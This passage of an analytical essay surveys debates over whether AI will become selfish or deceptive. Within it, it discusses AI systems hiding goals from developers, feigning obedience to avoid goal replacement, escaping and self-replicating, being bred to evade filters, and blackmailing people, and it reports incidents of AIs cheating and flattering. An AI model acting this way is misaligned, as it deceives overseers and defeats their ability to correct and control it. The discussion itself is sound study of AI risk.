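Natural selection tends to favour selfishness, so Hendrycks expects the same result in AI. He thinks companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to AI systems in order to beat their rivals. He predicts that the most effective agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Boudry quotes this prediction in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), an essay for general readers about a paper he wrote with another philosopher, Simon Friederich.

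Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, yet breeders have made most of them friendly by not breeding aggressive ones. Selection produces selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce. When people choose, the result depends on what they want.

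Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems pass it easily, because people decide which models to develop, copy and release. GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. But a domesticated population can still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

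Hendrycks would say that competition leaves developers little choice about what to select. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power, both dangerous industries, became much safer while firms competed. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry adds that even rival states would not want weapons that turned on their makers.

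They acknowledge two differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers don't understand its inner workings as they understand a reactor's. Boudry and Friederich reply that early plant and animal breeders knew nothing about genes, yet their selection was not blind. This is a fair answer to the claim that ignorance makes selection blind, but it is less reassuring about safety, because some of those breeders accidentally produced poisonous potatoes.

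A more serious problem is that breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and a scheming AI would hide the ones they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that this reasoning is nearly circular, because an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. They add that a truly Darwinian process would require many generations of AI, each slightly more selfish than the last, without any developer noticing and reversing the trend.

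The reply answers Hendrycks's argument but not Bostrom's. An AI doesn't have to be selfish to hide its goals. If it wanted to save whales and expected its developers to replace that goal, it would have a reason to look obedient. Boudry and Friederich say their paper doesn't cover instrumental convergence, and they don't claim to have ruled out other kinds of disaster, some of which still worry Friederich.

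### AI that reproduces without permission

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for computing power without human supervision. They disagree with him about how close AI systems are to doing this.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think it may be close. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They argue that domestication is a misleading comparison. Farmers select for traits like milk and corn yield, which don't affect their control over the animal or plant, but AI developers select for intelligence, which narrows the intelligence gap that lets people stay in control.

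Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. Like the Deep Blue example, this shows that skill alone doesn't create a wish to escape, but it is weak evidence about systems that can act outside a game.

Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some people will then select models that are better at evading filters or attacking computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by many breeders instead of one, as with medieval crops. He is right that it isn't blind selection, but people who breed AI systems to evade controls could create the same danger.

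The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code and testing the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce offspring.

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape and reproduce. He accepts a warning from Müller and colleagues that imperfect attempts to destroy them would favour the ones best at surviving, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good, and observes that predators rarely kill off all their prey. In a footnote he admits that our ancestors were an important exception, since they drove several species of large animals to extinction.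 He thinks people would be better placed than those animals because they would have obedient AI systems on their side. This defence works only if those systems are capable enough and truly obedient.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, reports that the three authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry considers the alarm overstated, but he also thinks self-replicating AI agents should probably be illegal. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. A ban would still need a test for when a system can evolve. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders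 and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

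## The argument that greater intelligence brings better values

A machine with no drive for power could still have a useless or harmful goal. But some people expect a superintelligence to want what is right, because a mind more intelligent than any human's would also understand morality better and would act on what it understood. If so, people don't have to work out how to give machines good goals, only how to make them intelligent.

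Yudkowsky once believed that any superintelligence would automatically do the right thing. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls his reasoning from 1997. He had worked out his own moral code by thinking, so he assumed that better thinking would produce a better code. As support, he noted that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He also had an argument that he liked to call formal. If life has no meaning, it doesn't matter what a superintelligence does, so we can assume that life has meaning. A superintelligence would then discover that meaning and feel compelled to act on it.

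He later saw that he had equated what is right with what would persuade any mind, without giving a reason. There might be moral truths that some minds know and ignore. He had also never explained how a machine would find these truths, beyond saying that it would be very clever. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he calls his old view a mysterious answer to a mysterious question. By 2001 he was urging programmers to build friendliness into machines. The list of claims he later put to Caplan includes "moral internalism is false", which means that a mind can judge an act to be right without wanting to do it.

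### Have people grown better by growing smarter?

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI, argues that people have become morally better mostly because they have become smarter. Forty thousand years ago, he says, people lived in tribes of a few hundred and were almost constantly at war. Human genes have hardly changed since then, yet people now live mostly at peace in societies that span continents, so Hall concludes that their ideas must have improved. He thinks an AI could go further because it would be made entirely of human ideas, without the animal inheritance.

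Hall uses "smarter" to mean that societies have accumulated knowledge, not that individuals have better brains. Much of that knowledge consists of institutions such as courts and police forces, which restrain people who are roughly equal in strength. It isn't obvious that a single, far stronger mind would improve in the same way.

Hall also argues that intelligence should make an agent honest. Cheating benefits the cheater only in the short term, and a more intelligent agent sees this more clearly. He cites World Bank figures from 2006, in which about 80% of rich countries' wealth consists of things like education, trust and the rule of law, and only 2% consists of natural resources. A thief undermines the first kind of wealth to get at the second. An AI that expected to live forever would have even more to lose, because it would have to hide its crimes forever.

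Hall also argues from trade. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all eight. You now have 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. You both gain, even though you are faster at making both goods, and Hall expects AIs to gain from trading with people in the same way.

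But the example only compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone. An AI that could copy itself might instead take over Joe's workshop. Two copies working eight hours each could make the same eight doohickeys, plus 112 widgets, which is more than twice as many widgets as the AI would have after trading. So honesty is the best policy only when the other side can punish you or has something you can't take.

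Hall more or less accepts this. The first item on his list of bad news is the possibility that AIs will differ so much in ability that they have little reason to help one another. He also expects companies to build selfish AIs, and thinks it almost certain that someone will build an AI without a conscience, which he calls a "superhuman psychopath". He hopes people will give AIs good traits that a self-improving machine would have no reason to discard, such as the ability to make promises that others can rely on. He thinks such AIs could well be morally better than us, but he doesn't think intelligence guarantees it.

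### Experiments on intelligence and cooperation

Hall states, without citing a source, that criminality falls as IQ rises. Experiments on cooperation give more direct evidence. The economist Garett Jones compared repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments from many American universities in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008). Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance test. But universities differ in many other ways, so intelligence may not be the whole explanation.

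Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) tested the link more directly in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They divided volunteers into groups of higher and lower measured intelligence that were otherwise similar, and had each group play among themselves. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. The difference disappeared when the experimenters made each game likely to end sooner, so that players had less to gain from a partner's future goodwill.

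That last result suggests that the more intelligent players cooperated largely because they saw that it would benefit them. Their cooperation was at least partly an instrumental goal, and a machine that nobody could punish or replace would have no such reason to cooperate. The players were also all human, so they probably had similar feelings about fairness and betrayal. The difference in intelligence between the groups was tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligence. More generally, the philosopher David Chalmers writes in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, that if an AI's motives differ from ours, there is little reason to think that conclusions drawn from human values will apply to it.

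### Aaronson and the value of education

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, finds the orthogonality thesis hard to reconcile with a belief in education. He argues that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, it is good for people to have knowledge only if they already share your values, and you should prefer everyone else to stay ignorant. Aaronson thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and he credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women.

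He therefore proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". A superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a few brilliant and well-read people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from goals to that extent. A correlation can be expressed as the cosine of an angle, so a right angle means a correlation of zero, 80 degrees a correlation of about 0.17, and 60 degrees a correlation of 0.5. Intelligence would account for only about 3% of the variation in goals at 80 degrees, but 25% at 60 degrees.

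His main evidence is the Second World War, which he calls a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the cleverest people. He says Nazi professors were mostly second-rate, and that the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions.

This evidence is weak. Many of the scientists who helped the Allies were Jews who had fled a government that had dismissed them and would have killed them. Their flight shows that persecution drives talent away, but people of all abilities flee persecution. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, whose contribution to the victory owed little to moral superiority.

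Aaronson's point about education is better, but it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Most people already have some sympathy for others. A man who supports slavery because he believes that slaves hardly suffer may change his mind when he learns how much they suffer, because he already has some sympathy for them. The same lesson would have no effect on a mind without sympathy. Hume's theory predicts this, so education can improve people even if it would not improve a paperclip maximiser. A commenter on *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay that discusses Aaronson's argument, adds that many failures to cooperate come from stupidity as well as malice, and that someone should test whether college makes students more ethical.

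Aaronson estimates about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction.

### Moral learning as part of general learning

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests how intelligence and good values could be connected inside a mind. If engineers built a general intelligence first and added ethics afterwards, someone could presumably remove the ethics without making the machine less intelligent. But if a mind learns to notice what matters morally in much the same way as it learns everything else, removing its moral sensitivity might damage the rest of its intelligence.

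Railton starts from how children learn. An infant has to predict the things that affect it most, which are mainly people. By nine months it can tell what someone is trying to do. Over the next few years it learns that others may have different desires and different beliefs, including false ones. It also watches how adults treat one another and works out whom to trust. By the age of three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it causes harm or is unfair. Railton compares this with language, which AI systems can learn from examples without any built-in grammar, and suggests that they could learn ethics in a similar way.

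Railton finds support in research showing that psychopaths, whom films often portray as cold geniuses, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. Manipulative people can be clever and successful, but Railton argues that they exploit communities of knowledge they could not have built. In trust games, where one player hands over money and hopes the other will return some, such people are more likely to choose the strategy that economists call rational. No known society consists mainly of people who choose that strategy, and the societies that cooperate most effectively are the furthest from doing so. Similarly, driverless cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data for their own advantage.

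The driverless cars also show the limits of the argument, because sharing data would help them learn faster even if they cared nothing for pedestrians. A superintelligence made of many copies with the same goal might cooperate perfectly with itself and need no one else. The evidence on psychopaths is also hard to apply to machines. Poor attention and weak impulse control may help to cause psychopaths' bad behaviour, but a machine could have excellent attention and foresight and still have no concern for people.

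Railton says that a machine would not need human feelings to respond well to ethical matters, but it would have to model what others feel and want and give "intrinsic weight" to their goals. His account of learning explains well why a machine would model people, because a mind that lives among them has to predict them. It doesn't explain why the machine would give their goals intrinsic weight, because a mind can also use an accurate model of people to exploit them, as a con artist does.

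Railton's suggestion is best understood as a claim about how people should build AI. He doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral. *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review essay, says that developers are arguably already following his suggestion when they train language models to conform to community standards. The review adds that the choice of training data is a moral choice, since a model that learns from the internet can also learn the racism there.

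### If Kant was right

Another argument links intelligence to morality through rationality. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) asks what would follow if Kant was right that a fully rational being is fully moral. If more intelligent beings are also more rational, and more rational beings are more moral, then an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be far more moral than people as well as far more intelligent.

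Chalmers sees a drawback for anyone who hopes to choose a machine's values, because each generation of machines might reject the values of the last as irrational, including the ones that people had carefully put in. This would be good only if the new values were better.

Chalmers also doubts the argument's two links, from intelligence to rationality and from rationality to morality. A system may be intelligent without being rational, or Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already contains morality and that a clever machine could lack. If the links are only tendencies, more intelligent systems may not even tend to be more moral. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.7 with rationality, and rationality has a correlation of 0.7 with morality, the correlation between intelligence and morality could be anything from −0.02 to 1. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says that he can't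 be certain. He notes that people who write about AI tend to assume a mind whose goals are separate from its reasoning, and that it isn't obvious that all AIs will have such a mind, or that we do.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* takes Kant's side more confidently. It assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It argues that a machine would need to know calculus and many other abstract truths to take over the world. A machine that could discover those could presumably discover moral truths too, and would act on them if it was really rational. The essay accepts that we can imagine a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips, but says this proves little, because we can also imagine one that rejects evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that. The essay gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and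 the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance. It still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

The comparison with evolution works only if wanting paperclips is a kind of factual mistake. The essay appeals to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and says that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference. But Parfit stipulated that the man has no false beliefs and knows that the pain will be just as bad and will be his. If he is irrational, as Parfit thought, he is irrational despite knowing these facts, so more knowledge would not necessarily make him rational.

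### Petersen's argument from goals that must be learned

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to get from intelligence to ethics without assuming that there are moral truths to discover. The first four steps use ideas that Bostrom already accepts, and the fifth is Petersen's own addition:

1. A goal of any complexity has too many details for programmers to specify in advance.
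2. A machine with such a goal must therefore learn what the goal is.
3. It does this by making its goals and beliefs fit together as a coherent whole.
4. Coherence requires it to respect the goals of its future selves and copies.
5. By the same reasoning, it must respect the goals of the people who made it, and then those of people in general.
6. Making one's goals cohere with everyone else's is ethical reasoning.

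Even the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves unclear what counts as a paperclip. Do staples count? Does a clip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it snaps when used? What if it could never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips? If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

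It is hard to see how a machine could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones. If the machine judges its goal by some deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no such standard, any change to the goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and answers that coherence can guide learning without being a goal itself. People seem to learn this way when they work out what they really want. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth to money, we don't usually say that he has merely found a better route to some goal he always had.

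For the fourth step, Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who is as indifferent to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. To save on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel. She therefore has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent planner would need to cooperate better with its later selves than she does.

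For software, a "later self" might be an upgraded version or one of a thousand copies, and there may be no fact about which of them is the same individual. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would therefore not sharply distinguish its own future from that of a descendant with the same purpose. It would also see itself as a descendant of its designers and would try to learn why they wanted paperclips. Because its designers' goals are connected to those of other people, it would eventually take everyone's goals into account.

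The fifth step is the least convincing. A machine may want its successors to pursue its goals because it has those goals now, but this gives it no reason to adopt the goals of whoever came before it. People know that natural selection shaped them to have children, and many use contraception without feeling incoherent. Petersen also accepts that coherence alone doesn't make anyone good, because one can imagine a thoroughly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

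A reader commenting on the essay about orthogonality compared all possible sets of beliefs and values to a huge spider's web with many centres, each of them fully coherent. In this picture, reasoning moves a mind along the strands towards a centre, but which one it reaches depends on where it started. A machine that started out valuing paperclips might become perfectly coherent without getting any closer to ethics.

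Petersen thinks each step of his argument is plausible but that all of them together are much less so, and he gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. (Six independent steps, each 82% likely, would give the same figure.) He also allows an important exception. If programmers could describe a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, the machine might have nothing to learn about its goal, and the argument wouldn't apply.

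### Häggström's three premises

These versions leave it unclear how much one has to believe before intelligence guarantees good behaviour. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered moral realism as one of four challenges to the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, and found the challenges "far from conclusive". Two years later, Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, spelled out the premises that the moral argument needs:

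1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Without the third premise, the machine could know what is right and not act on it. Häggström imagines an AI whose only goal is to win at Go and that calculates that killing everyone would improve its chances. It can easily discover that this would break the Ten Commandments, but unless that discovery also motivates it to act differently, it will keep pursuing its original goal.

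Häggström admits that much of his case for worrying about AI fails if all three premises are true. Like Arbital, he had argued that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would keep that goal. But this assumes that a machine can have making paperclips as a stable final goal, which is impossible if the premises are true.

Even a moral superintelligence might not spare people. If the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible, the machine would have a moral reason to use our atoms for something that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do.

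The first and third premises resemble views that philosophers have long debated. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism. In the same group, 41.18% accept or lean towards motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it.

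From these figures, we can only work out that the share holding both views is between about 7% and 41%. It cannot exceed the 41.18% who hold the less common view, and it is smallest if everyone who rejects one view accepts the other, which gives 65.35 + 41.18 − 100 = 6.53%. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be 0.6535 × 0.4118, or about 27%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would put the true figure below 27%.

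Häggström's premises have less support than even this overlap suggests. Ordinary internalism implies only some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh. Many internalists also restrict their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may be neither.

Häggström concludes that the premises lower the risk from AI without removing it. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that the premises are true and that a moral machine would spare us, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if either is false. Your estimate of the overall risk would then be 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%.

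### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Dung replies separately to each kind of argument. He answers the claim that moral and general intelligence develop together by pointing out that even the best moral reasoner might not care what it ought to do. Bostrom (2006) likewise thought that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, but that its designers would still have to choose its original motives. Dung also argues that a machine that wants only paperclips would usually have no more reason to adopt a moral goal than a footballer has to stop wanting his own team to win.

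But people do revise their final goals, which suggests that this account is incomplete. Dung proposes that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are hard to reconcile with that. His better answer is that machines may differ from people, because training can fix an AI's goals separately from its ability to reason.

His reply to the argument from internalism is more original. Philosophers have long argued about amoralists, people who understand morality very well but feel no pull to act on it. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and never follows it. A strict internalist denies that such a person sincerely judges anything to be wrong. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so the internalist can accept that the professor exists and doesn't predict that the professor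 will start behaving well. On this view, the professor might be using the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong.

According to internalism, a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips was never making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

This shows that "know" is ambiguous in Häggström's second and third premises. If knowing a moral truth means being able to give the right answer and defend it, a superintelligence would probably know moral truths, but nothing guarantees that it would act on them. Some existing AI systems call an act harmful and then do it. If knowing a moral truth includes wanting to act on it, the third premise becomes much easier to accept, but we no longer have any reason to think that intelligence is enough to know moral truths. The argument works only if both premises are true under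 the same meaning of "know".

A defender could say that a mind unmoved by suffering doesn't fully understand it, just as someone who has never seen red doesn't fully understand colour. Such a mind would therefore not be superintelligent. It may lack this understanding, but superintelligence is usually defined only by performance. A machine with the same gap could still write the best books on ethics and outmanoeuvre every government.

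### Whether abilities limit goals

If Dung is right, moral knowledge alone won't make a machine good. But he leaves open the possibility that some abilities can be learned only by a mind that already has certain goals. He says a critic would have to show this to undermine the orthogonality thesis, and Railton comes closest to trying.

Engineers can train video game programs to pursue almost any score, which is some evidence against limits on the goals an intelligent system can have, but harder real-world tasks may be different. A system that has to run laboratories and negotiate contracts may need a much richer set of rewards than one that collects points, and only some sets of rewards may produce those abilities. There is also a dispute about whether systems trained only to imitate examples have goals at all. If they don't, evidence from rewards may have little bearing on them.

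Even if some abilities require particular goals, those goals need not favour people. Learning to do science might require curiosity and patience, and working in a team might require a preference for reliable partners. A machine could have all of these and still treat humans as an obstacle. The hopeful view needs some ability to require concern for beings that are much weaker than the machine and can do nothing for it, and no one has identified such an ability.

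Häggström, developing a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a middle position between the orthogonality thesis and full moral convergence. As a machine improves itself, its goals may change. They can end up almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and always end up the same if full convergence is right. But there might instead be a limited number of possible end points, some good for people and some terrible. The task would then be to find out which are which and give the machine a starting point that leads to a good one.

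## The argument that AI trained on human writing will have human values

Most of the arguments so far concern a mind built from scratch. Yudkowsky's AI of 2001 had only the drives its programmers gave it, Armstrong's designer could pick almost any goal, and Gallow gave Sia its desires at random. Today's leading AI systems are instead large language models, which first learn to predict human writing and then go through further training. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine would not have a human drive unless something put it there, and training on human writing might do that. If it does, a superintelligence developed from these models could start with roughly human values.

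### Where values could enter

The first stage, called pretraining, works roughly like this:

1. Developers gather billions of documents that people have written.
2. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to each word that might come next.
3. A training program checks which word did come next. It then slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, so that the model would have given that word a higher probability.
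4. The program repeats this through the whole collection.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a medical report that breaks off just before a patient's ammonia level. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, but the next word is "normal". Training programs usually measure the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual word. Here the error is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and it would have been 0.36 if the word had been "elevated". Training then adjusts the model to weaken whatever inside it favoured "elevated". Because the model has to predict a measurement that the doctor only had to write down, it must learn some medicine as well as how doctors write to do well on many such reports.

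Learning what people value also helps a model predict text. After a character in a novel betrays a friend, a model that has learned that people tend to feel guilty about betrayal will predict the next page better than one that hasn't.

The second stage turns the predictor into an assistant, usually by several methods. People write good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the ones they prefer. Some companies add a written set of principles. The model may also attempt tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. These models therefore learn to do more than predict the next word, as *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out on the blog Experience Machines.

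Values could enter at any of these points. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), said that someone who asks an AI a question is really asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler", referring to the people who write the sample answers. Written principles add the company's values. Tests reward any method that passes them, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

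### Whether knowledge and values come together

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes the argument furthest. Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defines values broadly as systematic preferences, so they include a sense of what is useful or worth noticing as well as what is right. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. An agent in the real world has far more possible courses of action than it could ever examine.
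2. It therefore needs a sense of which ones are relevant, and that sense depends on values.
3. Animals got theirs from evolution. Language models get theirs from human writing, which mixes facts with judgements about what is good.
4. A language model therefore learns human values along with its knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to it.

The argument starts with a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could score them all with a utility function. A language model avoids the problem by choosing among continuations that its training has made plausible. If it has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly choose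 something like "morally wrong", because that is the kind of thing people write.

Heylighen applies this to the paperclip machine. A language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would draw on what people have written about materials and machinery. He says there is zero probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a sensible next step. A developer could force the model to judge every step only by how many paperclips it would produce, but Heylighen thinks this would bring back the frame problem. The machine would have to foresee every obstacle, including termites, rust and nesting birds. It would also have to work out how its solutions would affect one another, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites would cause more rust.

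He is right that an agent needs a sense of relevance, but it doesn't have to get one from people. Go has even more possible games than chess, and in 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. It learned which moves were worth considering from its wins and losses, without any human games to study. Go is much simpler than the real world, but the example shows that human values aren't the only way to deal with the frame problem. The termites aren't a serious difficulty either. A builder who can't list every obstacle can still deal with the main ones, and so could a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

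Heylighen also describes a danger that weakens his conclusion. A model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating facts about the user's boss and use them for blackmail, so developers have to train it not to. Blackmail is a plausible step for the model because people do it and write about it. Learning from human writing may therefore rule out plans that no human would consider, but it doesn't rule out common human wrongs.

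Even if Heylighen is right about minds that learned from us, paperclip maximisers remain possible, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires. But companies would be unlikely to produce one by training a language model.

Like Pinker, Heylighen thinks AI has no drive to dominate. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, while a language model has only "acquired preferences" and works on goals that its users supply. But a user's goal could still give an agent a reason to stay switched on. Heylighen answers that a model with many partly conflicting values would not take any one of them to extremes, just as people's appetite and their wish to lose weight limit each other. This is plausible for a model that answers questions, but less certain for an agent that developers have trained to pursue one result for weeks at a time.

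### Training as upbringing

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that training an AI is more like upbringing than evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing a person learns during life. Training directly adjusts all the connections in a network, which is closer to how a brain learns. They think the results of such learning are fairly predictable. For example, a person raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too.

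History makes this example less reassuring. Medieval Christians grew up with that rule, yet many merchants charged interest under other names, such as by hiding it in the exchange rate between two currencies. Their upbringing predicted what they would defend in public better than it predicted what they did when money was at stake.

Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in incidents where AI systems cheated, flattered or blackmailed people, or praised Hitler. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people do all of these things, so the incidents fit a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones. A reader of their essay was not much reassured, because a single human who became superintelligent would probably be dangerous too.

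Alexander Turner, who led the 2021 proof about power, argued more generally that researchers should learn from how people acquire values. Some researchers had been asking how to make an idealised agent like AIXI care about diamonds. Turner, developing an idea of Pope's, pointed out that some people already do. Some process involving genes and experience must therefore produce that concern, and anyone who understood the process would know at least one way to give a general intelligence a goal. The same goes for more important values. The genome can't describe your particular children, yet most parents come to love theirs. If crude inborn rewards and ordinary learning can achieve that, developers may not have to specify an AI's values exactly. Turner expected the first general AI to acquire its values much more as people do than as AIXI would.

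Some critics replied that people treat one another well partly because they are about equally powerful, and that people treat animals much worse. Defenders answered that parents love their helpless children, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals. They also argued by analogy that the principles of bird flight apply to aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can.

Parents show that a powerful mind can care about a weak one for its own sake, and humans are probably the best evidence we have on how a general intelligence comes to care about anything. But Turner's argument is about how people learn, and a language model learns mainly from what people have written. A child's inborn responses to faces, pain and comfort help turn experience into affection, while a model can be trained on descriptions of affection without having those responses. Turner's argument therefore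 gives us good reason to study how human values form, but less reason to trust pretraining to reproduce them.

People also behave well partly because others give them reasons to. *Alignment is social*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from human societies, describes the fundamental alignment challenge of those societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems. A machine with ordinary human values might therefore behave as badly as people have when nobody could stop them.

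### Predicting people and being like them

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people is different from being like them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a language model playing a sea captain doesn't become one, and that a model that acts friendly isn't necessarily kind underneath. The same model can continue a priest's sermon or a murderer's confession, so it can represent both sets of values without sharing either. Another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, treats each such character as a mask and says that what matters is the machinery that chooses the mask.

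This reply is strongest against the idea that pretraining is enough, because a model that has only learned to predict has no settled character that could hold the values. The reply is weaker after the second stage of training, which teaches the model to play one character in most of its work. An actor who played one character, a kind man, every waking hour for years and had no other life would be hard to distinguish from a kind man. Yudkowsky and Soares can conclude that the friendliness is only a role if something else with different goals lies behind it. They think something like that probably exists, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what machinery produces the friendly behaviour.

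Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that one could doubt anybody's motives this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody would believe it without specific evidence. However, we trust the colleague because we know a lot about how people behave, including when they could do harm and get away with it. We have also seen a lot of AI behaviour by now, but mostly in situations where the AI had little power and little to gain from misbehaving.

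*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a model can learn by predicting without its thoughts being predictions. Children learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but someone working out a sum is just doing arithmetic. Similarly, knowing that a model learned to predict the words of kind people doesn't tell us whether it became kind or found some other way to produce the same words.

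Carlsmith takes a middle position. He thinks human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motives because the model learns them so early, but that those motives may still be strange.

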